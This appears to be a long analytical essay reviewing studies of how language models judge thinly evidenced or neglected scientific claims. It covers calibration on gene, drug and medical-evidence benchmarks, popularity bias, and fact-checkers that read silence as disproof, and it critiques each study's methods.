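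When Uzunoglu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, correct and incorrect new formulas rose together. The extra discoveries disappeared when the last stage of training went over the same examples three or five times, and calibration worsened as the share of single examples rose. Training only on DNA did not help the model find materials.

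The main experiment resembles a choice that funders face between another study of a familiar subject and a first study of a new one. Training sets made up of first studies worked better. This suggests that scattered early work on neglected topics may be valuable, but a formula in a database is much simpler than a claim about health. The researchers counted correct formulas and did not measure the probability the models gave to a particular claim, so the experiment cannot show whether the models gave real but unseen materials too low a probability.

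### Little-studied genes

Research on genes is uneven, so questions about them test more directly what models know about neglected science. In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) built more than 540,000 questions about over 190,000 human gene entries from public databases. They tested 27 models on a sample of 2,710 questions. They repeated each multiple-choice question with the correct option in every position, because models can favour a position regardless of its content.

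Huang and colleagues used gene names to compare much-studied with little-studied genes. A name beginning with "LOC" is a provisional label for a predicted gene without a standard symbol yet, and such genes typically have few papers written about them. Models were substantially more accurate on genes without LOC names in all three tasks they compared.

Besides a lack of research, the genes' names could explain the difference. The name of a well-studied gene often contains a clue to the answer, while "LOC" followed by a number contains almost none, so even a person who had read nothing about either gene would do better on the one with an informative name. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing little-studied genes that have proper names, or by giving well-studied genes made-up labels together with a description that identifies them.

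Another group of questions had "no right answer" as the correct option, and any other choice counted as a hallucination. Larger and more recent models generally did better on these. Models did better on questions about a gene's alternative names than on questions about which chromosome it is on.

The scoring of these questions deserves some suspicion because Huang and colleagues marked a question as having no right answer when the databases recorded no value. A gene has a location whether or not a database lists it, so for chromosomes the option scored as correct means only "not on record". A model that worked out the true location from other evidence would be marked wrong. The questions fairly test whether a model invents facts, but a model could also score well by treating whatever is absent from the database as nonexistent.

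On questions with several correct options, models were usually right about the options they chose but left out many valid ones. This is closer to underweighting, because the model was shown the valid options and did not choose them. It doesn't prove underweighting, though, because a model that gave an option a well-calibrated 40% probability of being correct might leave it out as more likely wrong than right.

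Supplying the relevant literature did not reliably help. When Huang and colleagues added abstracts to questions about gene function, the models found fewer of the valid terms and produced more unsupported ones. This may be because the models copied phrases from the abstracts, while the answer key required terms from a standard vocabulary.

The newest models in the comparison were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-5 had the best overall score, about 62 out of 100. Developers have since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5. The gap between much-studied and little-studied genes may be smaller in these newer models.

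### Ranking an obscure cause too low

Most of these experiments measure accuracy. When a model gives the wrong chromosome for an obscure gene, it has often just made up an answer with confidence, so the error does not show that it rated the true answer too low. Diagnosis is a better test for underweighting because researchers can include the true cause in a list of candidates and see how the model rates it.

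Neeley, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models*, tested models on 1,353 patients whose genetic disease doctors had already traced to a particular gene. The models received a patient's symptoms and a list of 5, 25 or 50 genes, one of which was the cause. The researchers instructed the models to use gene function or animal studies where direct human data were insufficient, so the models weren't limited to published cases.

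GPT-4, the best of the five models, ranked the true cause first among 50 genes in 19% to 44% of cases, depending on where the patients came from. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. But genes with more submissions to ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants, also tended to rank higher. Neeley and colleagues see this as a bias towards well-studied genes that could hide less familiar causes. The models are old and also had more basic problems. They ranked genes lower when the genes came later in the list, and with 50 candidates GPT-4 omitted the true cause in 18% to 33% of cases.

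A preference for well-documented genes is sometimes justified. Suppose two genes fit a patient's symptoms equally well, and in 100 earlier patients like this one, the famous gene was the cause 80 times and the obscure one 20 times. A model that gives the obscure gene a 20% probability is correct, and a model that gives it 2% underweights it. Both models rank the famous gene first and would misdiagnose the same 20 patients, so we can't distinguish the models by their rankings alone.

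Doctors had already diagnosed every patient in this sample, which is easier when the gene is already known to cause disease. A model that favoured well-known genes would therefore do better on this sample than on patients whose disease comes from a gene not yet linked to any illness.

The same kind of data would allow a better test, because GPT-4 was instructed to give a probability for each gene. Researchers could take the little-documented genes that the model rated at about 2% and count how many were the true cause. If 10 in 100 were, the model had given those genes too low a probability.

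Neeley and colleagues also tried a remedy. They split the candidate genes at random into groups of five, had GPT-3.5 rate the genes in each group, repeated this with new groups, and averaged the ratings. The true cause moved up the rankings, which they attribute partly to a weaker bias towards famous genes. A simpler explanation for at least some of the gain is that GPT-3.5 left nearly two-thirds of the genes out of its answer when given 50 at once, but almost always rated all of them when given five.

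A later study varied popularity directly. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, took questions with a fixed correct answer and changed only the three wrong options. In one version, all the wrong options had more Wikipedia page views than the correct answer, and in another they all had fewer. If popularity made no difference, a model would score about the same on both. These are the results for 874 questions that require several steps of reasoning:

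| Model | Correct when wrong options are more popular | Correct when wrong options are less popular |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.6% | 31.0% |

The two large commercial models scored about nine percentage points lower when the wrong options were famous. This is good evidence of a bias towards familiar names, although even these models are no longer the newest. The three small models scored no lower. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous option with no connection to the question may be easy to rule out, which could hide a bias towards choosing it.

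Some of their more dramatic figures are weaker than they look. In a test of five small models, 99.8% of the errors in the version with famous wrong options were choices of an option more popular than the correct answer, but every wrong option in that version was more popular by design. They also report that accuracy fell from 45% when models chose obscure options to 3% when they chose very popular ones, while confidence stayed about the same. But few of the correct answers were very popular, so a very popular choice was nearly always wrong, whatever had led the model to it.

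In another version, the correct option was "None of the above". The 22 open models chose it only 11% of the time and chose the most popular name 34% of the time. This error is too much belief in a popular name. If none of the genes on a patient's list were the cause, a model with this tendency would probably pick a famous one anyway.

A preference for popular options can affect a model's answer only when at least one of the options is popular. It could affect the answer to which chemical in a town's water had made people ill, if the candidates included both chloronitramide and trihalomethanes, which have long been regulated. Ranking trihalomethanes first might be entirely reasonable, so the evidence of bias would be that the model gave chloronitramide too little probability. The preference would not affect the answer to whether chloronitramide harms people, because that question has no famous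 alternative.

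## How models judge hypotheses when evidence is thin

To test a model for underweighting, researchers need claims whose truth is known to them but unavailable to the model. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gets such claims by hiding the results of real experiments. In its benchmark, EDB-Bio, a model estimates how likely a hypothesis is, given the results of related experiments.

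### One episode

EDB-Bio has about 96,000 episodes, each built around one hypothesis from one of three areas of biology. The hypothesis is that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a line of cancer cells, that a line of cancer cells needs a certain gene to grow, or that a genetic variant raises or lowers a human trait.

In one episode, the hypothesis is that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in HCT15, a line of bowel cancer cells. The model is given seven results. In two, belumosudil raised the gene's activity in other cancer cells, once strongly and once slightly. In another, a different drug had no clear effect on the gene in HCT15. The other four tested other drugs in other cells and also showed no clear effect. One of Igoe and colleagues' trained models gave the hypothesis a 20% chance. The experimental result withheld from the model showed that belumosudil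 raised the gene's activity in HCT15, so the hypothesis was false.

An episode includes up to 16 results. In one part of the test, models gave a probability before seeing any results and again after each result.

These hypotheses are a reasonable stand-in for untested claims. The drug experiments cover about 115 million combinations of drug, gene and cell line, and few of those can have been the subject of an article. A machine tested the combinations in bulk, so no scientist had to find a particular one promising first. The results for genetic variants, however, come from a catalogue of published findings.

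### Good rankings, low probabilities

In July 2026 Igoe and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which newer models have since overtaken. They also tested Qwen3, a smaller open model, and Ibis0, a family of models they trained from it.

Each model's score for ranking hypotheses is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Only the order of the probabilities matters, so a model that gave 2% to every true hypothesis and 1% to every false one would score 1.

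| Model | AUROC | Average gap between stated probability and share true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, answering at once | 0.661 | 31 points | 0.334 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 26 points | 0.288 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 24 points | 0.277 |
| Ibis0, answering at once | 0.773 | 3 points | 0.193 |
| Ibis0, classifier version | 0.820 | 7 points | 0.177 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.5 | 0 points | 0.25 |

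GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their Brier scores were slightly worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Their probabilities were too low overall. Igoe and colleagues call this "systematic underconfidence", a term that can mislead because a model that gives a hypothesis a 5% chance is very confident that it is false.

The models' Brier scores were poor mostly because of the scale of their probabilities. When Igoe and colleagues used known outcomes to shift and stretch each model's probabilities, the Brier scores improved to 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.200 for Claude Opus 5, while the rankings hardly changed. This correction requires settled hypotheses from the same area, which a neglected topic may not have.

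### Starting too low and reacting too strongly

The models also changed their probabilities too much in response to single results. A model can make this error even when its probabilities are too low.

Suppose a model starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then sees a result that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true. The result should double the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%. If the model overreacts and quadruples the odds, it reaches 31%. But if the right starting point was 50%, the right answer is now 67%, and 31% is still far too low. For a result that should halve the odds, a model that overreacts by quartering them would fall from 10% to below 3%, when the right answer from a 50% start is 33%.

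Igoe and colleagues summarise the size of a model's reactions in a number, β. They compare the logarithm of the factor by which the model changed the odds with how much the actual odds that a hypothesis was true differed after such changes. A β of 1 means the reactions were the right size, and a β below 1 means they were too large. In the example, the model quadrupled the odds when it should have doubled them, so β is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5.

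Every model had a β below 1. Qwen3 had the lowest, 0.13, when it answered without reasoning first, so its reactions were about eight times too large on the logarithmic scale. The version of Ibis0 that answers at once had the highest, 0.89, and the two commercial models fell in between. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem for models that write their probabilities as text, because part of each change is random variation between answers.

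Large reactions in opposite directions can cancel out. Claude Opus 5 moved the least towards the truth of any model tested, multiplying the odds of the correct answer by only about 1.4 on average after 16 results.

A model that assigns a neglected claim a very low probability might overreact when the first study appears, raising that probability too far because of one positive result.

How models react to inconclusive results is a more direct test of whether they treat a lack of evidence as disproof. In the drug experiments, 88% of the results that models saw were inconclusive, and most models barely changed their probabilities in response. This is some evidence that they don't treat it as disproof, although small reductions can add up. If each inconclusive result lowered the odds of a hypothesis by 5%, 14 of them would cut the odds by about half.

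### No evidence, poor evidence and rich evidence

Igoe and colleagues divided the episodes about equally into evidence-rich, evidence-moderate and evidence-poor groups. For the drug hypotheses, a rich episode has at least four statistically significant results from related experiments, a moderate one has one to three, and a poor one has none. If models underweight claims when evidence is thin, their probabilities should be furthest below the outcomes in the poor episodes. The paper doesn't report scores for each group, but other researchers could calculate them from each model's predictions, which Igoe and colleagues have released.

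The paper reports the average probability that a model gave to the correct answer when it had no evidence. That average cannot show whether a model starts by giving hypotheses a low probability of being true. Half of the hypotheses are true, so a model that answered 10% every time would give the correct answer 10% in half of the episodes and 90% in the other half. Its average would be 50%, the same as for a model that always answered 50%.

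The measure shows whether a model could tell true hypotheses from false ones before seeing any results. At that point, the classifier version of Ibis0 gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% on genetic variants, but only about 50% on the genes that cancer cells need. By the sixteenth result, every model's average probability for the correct answer had risen, though the two commercial models' gains on the cancer-cell genes were small enough to be due to chance.

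The commercial models' answers averaged below 50% across all stages, from no results to 16. They therefore probably started low, but these figures do not show how low.

### The base-rate objection

A low starting probability is an error in EDB-Bio because Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half would be true. Outside the benchmark, most hypotheses of this kind are false. About 9% of the drug measurements were significant, and a hypothesis also has to name the right direction to be true. Cancer cells needed the gene being tested in 9.7% of gene and cell line combinations. The standard instructions did not mention that half of the hypotheses were true, so a model that had learned these base rates would sensibly start at 10% or lower.

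Such a model would score poorly on this test. Suppose that 10% of hypotheses are true in nature, and that one forecaster always answers 10% while another always answers 50%. In nature, the first forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.25. On a set where half the hypotheses are true, the first scores 0.41 and the second still scores 0.25.

If the commercial models were relying on natural base rates, their probabilities should fit the benchmark worst in the areas where true hypotheses are naturally rare. The results for each area match that prediction:

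| Hypothesis | How common positive results are in the source | Average gap, GPT-5.6 Sol | Average gap, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug changes a gene's activity | About 9% of measurements | 33 points | 33 points |
| Cancer cells need a gene | 9.7% of combinations | 27 points | 31 points |
| A variant affects a trait | Most catalogue entries | 18 points | 8 points |

Both models ranked the hypotheses about genetic variants less well than those about cancer cells. So although the variant findings had already been published, more information about variants is not an obvious explanation for the smaller gap. Three areas are too few to settle the matter.

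The natural base rate also depends on how someone picks the hypothesis. A variant and a trait are almost never linked if picked at random, but usually are if taken as a pair from the catalogue. For the cancer cells, Igoe and colleagues used only genes that some cell lines need and others do not, so the 9.7% figure, which covers all genes, is only a rough guide.

Igoe and colleagues also told the models to start from 50%, which improved calibration modestly but made the rankings worse. The instruction should have removed most of the error if the only problem had been a sensible but unsuitable starting point, and if the models could change it on request. Overreaction may account for some of the remaining error, or the models may have been unable to follow the instruction fully. The rankings may have worsened because a model that starts every hypothesis at 50% discards what it knew about which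 ones were more plausible.

The low probabilities in EDB-Bio are therefore weak evidence of underweighting. A better test would use the same kinds of episodes in natural proportions, with about nine true hypotheses in every hundred for the drugs. Igoe and colleagues do not show that the probabilities were lower for neglected genes, so the test would also compare much-studied genes with little-studied ones, on which models tend to be less accurate.

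Biologists know the base rates here because machines tested so many combinations, but nobody has a base rate for most untested claims, including the claim that chloronitramide is harmful. This limits the objection, because a model that gave all such claims a 10% chance would be treating a guess as a measurement.

### What training on outcomes achieved

Igoe and colleagues trained Ibis0 with proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster its best expected score when it states the probability it actually believes. The Brier score is one example. If a forecaster believes that a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true, its expected penalty is 0.21 for answering 30%, 0.30 for answering 0%, and 0.25 for answering 50%. Exaggerating its confidence or moving toward 50% therefore increases its expected penalty.

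Two versions of Ibis0 write a probability and learned from a reward based on the Brier score. One answers immediately, and the other reasons in writing first, which made it slightly less accurate. The third version, the classifier, produces a number directly and learned from a related score. All three scored better than 0.25 in every area, and the classifier ranked hypotheses better than either commercial model. About half of the genetic-variant answers in the test had appeared as evidence in the training episodes, but leaving those out changed the overall Brier scores by at most 0.005.

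For a neglected topic, a model's performance in areas it was not trained on matters more. Igoe and colleagues trained classifiers on two of the areas and tested them on the third. Depending on the area, a classifier kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration that full training had produced, but almost none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones. Its Brier score in the unseen area was 0.234 for the cancer cells, 0.254 for the drugs and 0.299 for the genetic variants, so it beat a constant answer of 50%, which scores 0.25, only for the cancer cells.

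Even the calibration may not have carried over in a useful sense. Half of the hypotheses were true in all three areas, so a classifier that had learned only this proportion from two areas would look better calibrated in the third. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. If only 9% of hypotheses outside the benchmark are true and a model has learned to expect 50%, its answer of 80% should be 28%. Training that corrected underweighting on the benchmark would then have made the model overconfident outside it.

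### When medical reviewers could not tell

EDB-Bio gives models short summaries of experiments, but reviewers of medical research have to judge articles of uneven quality. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The models answered 284 questions about whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. This benchmark, MedEvidence, allows five answers:

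- **Higher, lower or no difference**, when the reviewers reached a conclusion.
- **Uncertain effect**, when the reviewers analysed the data but could not draw a conclusion.
- **Insufficient data**, when no study had examined the outcome or provided enough data to analyse.

The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of the questions. Models did best when the answer was "higher" or "lower", somewhat less well on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect". The more accurate models rarely chose "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference".

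One question was whether testing the contacts of covid-19 cases at school, instead of isolating them for ten days, changed the rate of infection. In the only study, infections with symptoms were about equally common in both groups. The reviewers considered the effect uncertain because many test results for staff were missing and the confidence interval was wide. All the models got the question wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", a mistake that Altman and Bland criticised in reports of small trials.

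Another question was whether at least 12 weeks of computerised cognitive training affects quality of life. None of the studies provided figures on quality of life, so the correct answer was "insufficient data", but only three of the 24 models chose it.

Models also accepted weak evidence for an effect. In a trial of methylphenidate for fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease, fatigue fell significantly in the group that took the drug but not in the placebo group. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced fatigue. The reviewers compared the improvements in the two groups directly and found no difference. Again, no model reached the same conclusion as the reviewers. This is overconfidence in a positive claim, the opposite of underweighting.

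Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lacked scientific scepticism. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every source agreed with the review, and 41% when none did. But they decided whether a source agreed by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that source alone. Sources that misled the model one at a time would probably also mislead it together, so the drop partly results from how they measured agreement. The individual cases are better evidence for their conclusion. Instructions to grade the quality of each study did not solve the problem, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20% when it was given them.

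The test may understate how readily the models express uncertainty, because each question mentions only "higher, lower, or the same" and the other two answers appear separately. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. AI agents that can search the web still appear to have difficulty drawing conclusions from medical studies. SciConBench, a Princeton benchmark of more than 9,000 questions based on Cochrane reviews, prevents agents from finding the published answers, and their conclusions score poorly for factual accuracy.

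A model may give a poor verdict even when it has information about the quality of the evidence. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that researchers can recover the strength of clinical evidence from a model's internal activity, but not from the grades it states.

### Confidence in climate statements

The UN climate panel, the IPCC, labels many statements in its reports as low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the evidence and how far scientists agree. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to supply them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time without a search engine. Three educated people who were not climate experts scored 36.2%, and random guessing would give 25%.

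Nearly all the models were overconfident. On a scale from 0 (low) to 3 (very high), their answers averaged up to 0.44 too high, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged only 0.07 too high. They mostly overrated statements that the panel had labelled low or medium, which had the thinnest evidence. Some of this is unavoidable, because a wrong answer about a "low" statement can only be too high. But the overall overconfidence probably has another cause as well, since errors on "very high" statements can only pull the average down.

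The models thus leaned towards believing climate statements and disbelieving EDB-Bio hypotheses. The choice of claims may explain both. Experts leave most claims with very low confidence out of a climate report, while random combinations of drug and gene rarely yield a true hypothesis. A model that judged each claim by how often similar claims are true would overrate the weak statements in the report and underrate hypotheses in a benchmark where half are true. The comparison is loose, however, because the panel's labels describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability that a statement is true.

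Lacombe and colleagues also varied how long Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 41.7% with no reasoning to 45.0% with a little, fell to 35.7% with more, and returned to 41.7% at the longest setting. Its overconfidence grew from 6% with no reasoning to 21% with a moderate amount. They conclude that longer reasoning consistently harms calibration. That claim is too strong, because this test covered one model and its accuracy partly recovered.

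Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 89.3% when it could use a search engine. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that models mainly lack access to evidence. But the climate reports are online, with the confidence level printed at the end of each statement, so the model may have found the answer there. It would find no such label for an untested claim.

A further test used 1,053 substances and other exposures that the World Health Organization's cancer agency has classified by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer. Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the strength of this evidence relative to the agency's experts, by 16% without reasoning and by up to 36% with it. But the agency mostly reviews substances that scientists already have some reason to suspect, so this result is a poor guide to how a model would judge a chemical that nobody has examined.

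## When models treat unmentioned claims as false

Automated fact-checking usually ends in a verdict instead of a probability. A language model reads a claim and some passages of evidence, then chooses one of three answers:

- **Supported**: the passages state the claim, or it follows from them.
- **Refuted**: the passages contradict the claim.
- **Not enough information**: the passages do neither.

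Suppose a model must judge the claim that chloronitramide in tap water harms people, using only a passage that reports how much of it chemists found in 40 samples. The right verdict is "not enough information". A model that answers "refuted" has treated a passage that doesn't mention harm as a finding of no harm. Researchers can count such errors because they know what the passages contain. However, the verdict describes only the evidence provided, so "not enough information" can be right whether the claim has a 2% or a 60% chance of being true.

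### A rule against reading silence as disproof

Some researchers who use models as fact-checkers already guard against this error. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, then checked samples of these articles by extracting up to ten claims from each and comparing them with Wikipedia or with pages from a list of reputable sites.

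The judge's instructions include a "critical rule" that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If the evidence does not mention something, the verdict on any claim about it must be "insufficient" (their name for "not enough information"), never "refuted". To refute a claim, the evidence must contain a statement incompatible with it. In one worked example, the claim is that a school opened in 1920. Evidence that it opened in 1850 refutes the claim, but evidence that it is in Paris and offers art programmes is insufficient.

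Saeed and Razniewski use the rule because a judge without it confuses "the evidence does not mention this" with "the evidence refutes this", which inflates the count of false claims. Even a little confusion would matter, because the evidence so often didn't mention the claim. When GPT-5-mini wrote about subjects that have a Wikipedia page, the judge found 68.4% of the claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. If it had wrongly marked one in ten of the insufficient claims as refuted (a hypothetical rate), the share of claims counted as false would have risen from 1.2% to about 4.3%.

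This error would distort the results most for obscure subjects. The project started from an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush and followed the links that the model put in each article. For subjects one link away, 4% of claims had insufficient evidence and 2% were refuted. For subjects six links away, 43% had insufficient evidence and 1% were refuted. If one in ten claims with insufficient evidence were again counted as refuted, the share of false claims would seem to rise from 2.4% to 5.3% as the subjects became more obscure, when it actually fell.

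The closest thing to a measurement of this effect comes from a second safeguard, a program that changed "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the judge's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention". It changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts. That figure includes only errors that the judge made despite the rule and that showed in the wording of its explanation. A judge without the rule could make many more such errors.

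A person also checked 99 of the verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed least often with "refuted" (82%, against 88% for "supported" and 94% for "insufficient"). Saeed and Razniewski explain that "refuted" verdicts are where people and the judge most often disagree about whether a passage contradicts a claim or merely fails to mention it. But one of their figures must be wrong, because 82% agreement means the person confirmed 27 refuted verdicts, and they report that the person considered only 24 claims refuted in total.

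The rule works better for obscure facts than for famous ones. If a long encyclopedia article about a politician does not mention a term as US president, the politician was almost certainly never president.

### Firm verdicts without the evidence

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models withhold judgment when evidence is missing, using 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The fact-checkers had supported 105 claims, refuted 105, found too little evidence on 45 and found conflicting evidence on 45.

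In the main test, models received the fact-checkers' evidence for each claim, mixed with passages written for other claims on related topics. The researchers then took the fact-checkers' evidence away and left only the passages about other claims. The instructions told the models to use nothing but the passages, and to answer "not enough information" if evidence was missing or partial. Two sizes of the open model Qwen 3.5 took this second test as judges:

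| Judge | Firm verdicts on 300 claims | Refuted | Supported | Same verdict as the fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 43 | 32 | 11 | 27 |
| 27 billion parameters | 21 | 14 | 7 | 17 |

Both judges abstained on most claims. When they did answer, they chose "refuted" two or three times as often as "supported", although the sample contained equal numbers of each. We would expect this pattern if the models sometimes treated unmentioned claims as false.

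The instructions could also have produced this pattern. A passage could refute a claim by contradicting any part of it, but had to cover the whole claim to support it, so a stray passage could more easily seem to refute a claim than support it. The models may also have remembered some of the answers. The smaller judge agreed with the fact-checkers on 63% of its 43 firm verdicts, compared with about 35% expected from blind guesses of "supported" or "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues therefore don't treat all 43 as errors.

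They also tested a more elaborate procedure, in which two copies of a model propose quotations for or against the claim and an auditor model decides what the quotations establish. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The passages included an answer saying that an unrelated news story had come from a prank website called React 365. The small model, in all three roles, decided that the vegan claim came from a prank website and returned "refuted". It mistook an irrelevant passage for a contradiction, so a rule against treating unmentioned claims as false would not have prevented the error. Requiring a genuine quotation did not help much either, since the procedure gave firm verdicts on 38 claims, nearly as many as the small judge alone.

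The larger judge's restraint made it less accurate than the smaller judge when the evidence was restored. It was right on 156 claims and the smaller judge on 186, mainly because the larger one answered "not enough information" 151 times and the smaller one 93 times. For example, one claim named two men who had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the eight-month sentences but did not name the men. The smaller judge accepted this as support, as the fact-checkers had, and the larger one did not.

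Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that the models could not separate claims with evidence from claims without it, and differed only in how readily they gave firm verdicts. Saying they could not separate the claims is too strong, because the smaller model gave 203 firm verdicts with the evidence and 43 without it. But the larger model gave fewer in both cases (146 and 21), so its low count without evidence may be part of a general tendency to give fewer firm verdicts. The comparison may be unfair to the larger model, because the researchers developed the instructions using the smaller one and turned off written reasoning.

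### The opposite error

A fact-checking system can also answer "not enough information" when the evidence refutes the claim. In a companion study, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave the smaller Qwen model 100 real-world claims and made the fact-checkers' evidence easy to find. The system answered "not enough information" on 30 claims and was right about six. Of the other 24, the fact-checkers had refuted 19, supported four and found conflicting evidence on one.

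The system withheld judgment too often in general, rather than being especially lenient towards false claims. The fact-checkers had refuted 66 of the 100 claims, so if the system had picked 30 claims at random for this verdict, about 20 would have been refuted ones, close to the actual 19.

The model was responsible for only some of this. It had received all the fact-checkers' evidence for 22 of the 23 claims they had supported or refuted. It declined to decide on eight of these, and on the other 14 an automatic safeguard changed its verdict to "not enough information". The safeguards were meant to block verdicts that the model could not tie to a passage. One checked who had said what whenever a claim contained a verb such as "said" or "declared". It blocked the verdict on a claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states", because it treated "states" as a verb. The safeguards reduced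 the number of correct verdicts on the 100 claims from 71 to 65.

In four of the eight cases where the model declined, the evidence showed that the claim had started on a satirical or fake news site. The fact-checkers counted this as refutation, while the model's answer was that the passages contained no information about the event itself. Both positions are defensible. Nothing in the passages contradicted the claim, but an event invented as a joke almost certainly did not happen.

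Other models also answered "not enough information" on claims labeled "supported" or "refuted". Across ten models given the same passages, the rate ranged from 8% to 38%, with the small Qwen model lowest. The researchers had not checked whether the passages contained enough information to judge the claims, so some of these answers may have been right.

The same study suggests that models may be more likely to give a verdict they shouldn't when the evidence contains related text. It included 65 claims about Wikipedia subjects for which the correct answer was "not enough information". For 39 of them, the collection of evidence contained nothing about the subject, and the system got only one wrong. For the other 26, the collection contained sentences that bore on a closely related claim, and the system got 15 wrong. The researchers then replaced the small collections with all 5.4 million pages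 of Wikipedia, which included pages on the subjects of all 65 claims. Correct answers fell from 49 to 14, and nearly all the errors were firm verdicts, both "supported" and "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the extra text justified any of these verdicts.

If the pattern holds for stronger models, they will probably treat many neglected claims as false, because plenty has usually been written about the subjects of those claims. A search for chloronitramide will find relevant pages about tap water, chloramine and legal limits, but none of them reports a test of whether the compound is harmful.

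### Noticing what is missing

To answer "this has not been tested", a model has to notice that something is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of this ability in *AbsenceBench*. They gave 14 models poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code, each with a copy missing about a tenth of its lines or numbers, and asked what had been deleted.

A program that compares the two versions line by line could solve the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, averaging 71 out of 100 on a score that penalises both missed deletions and false alarms. No model scored above 40 on the code. The models found additions much more easily. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems, three models scored about 99, compared with 30 to 74 for the same models on deleted lines.

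Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model gives weight to particular parts of its input. A model can attend to an added line but not to a deleted one, because nothing is left in the input. They report that marking each gap with the words "missing line" raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 67 to 83. This result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where the gaps are, which would help whatever the cause.

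These models are now old, but more recent work found a similar weakness in models that check clinical notes for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that neither rewording the question nor taking a vote among several answers made the models reliable. More reasoning helped but did not eliminate the weakness. The successful method was to give the model a list of facts and have it check whether the note contained each one, instead of asking it what was missing.

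These results are not evidence about what models believe. Fu and colleagues did not ask the models whether the deleted lines were true, and overlooking a missing line of a poem is not the same as judging it false. The models could also compare the edited copy with a complete original, but there is no complete list of the studies scientists should have done. This weakness is more likely to make a model leave out a caveat, such as that few studies have examined one of the causes it compares, than to make it treat an unmentioned claim as false.

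The list method could help here. Toxicologists could write down the standard questions about a chemical, such as whether it causes cancer or birth defects, and a model could check whether any study has addressed each one. The method would still miss questions the toxicologists didn't think to include.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several AI systems about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Perplexity, which is built around web search, also denied the capture and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. The AI critic Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's system got it right.

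WIRED considered the errors expected behaviour, because the training data of the ChatGPT version it used ended in September 2024, 16 months before the capture. The absence of the capture from those data was therefore no evidence that it had not happened. A low probability might still have been sensible, since the United States rarely captures foreign presidents. But the question was a hint that something had happened, and nothing in the training data could justify a flat denial.

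CJR blames the decision not to search. When its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Searching takes time and computing power, so such systems determine for each question whether to search. Perplexity's spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computation on it. In another test, dated 5 January, the Indian news site Republic World (2026) asked four systems whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro. Most used the web and answered accurately, but ChatGPT's answer was ambiguous.

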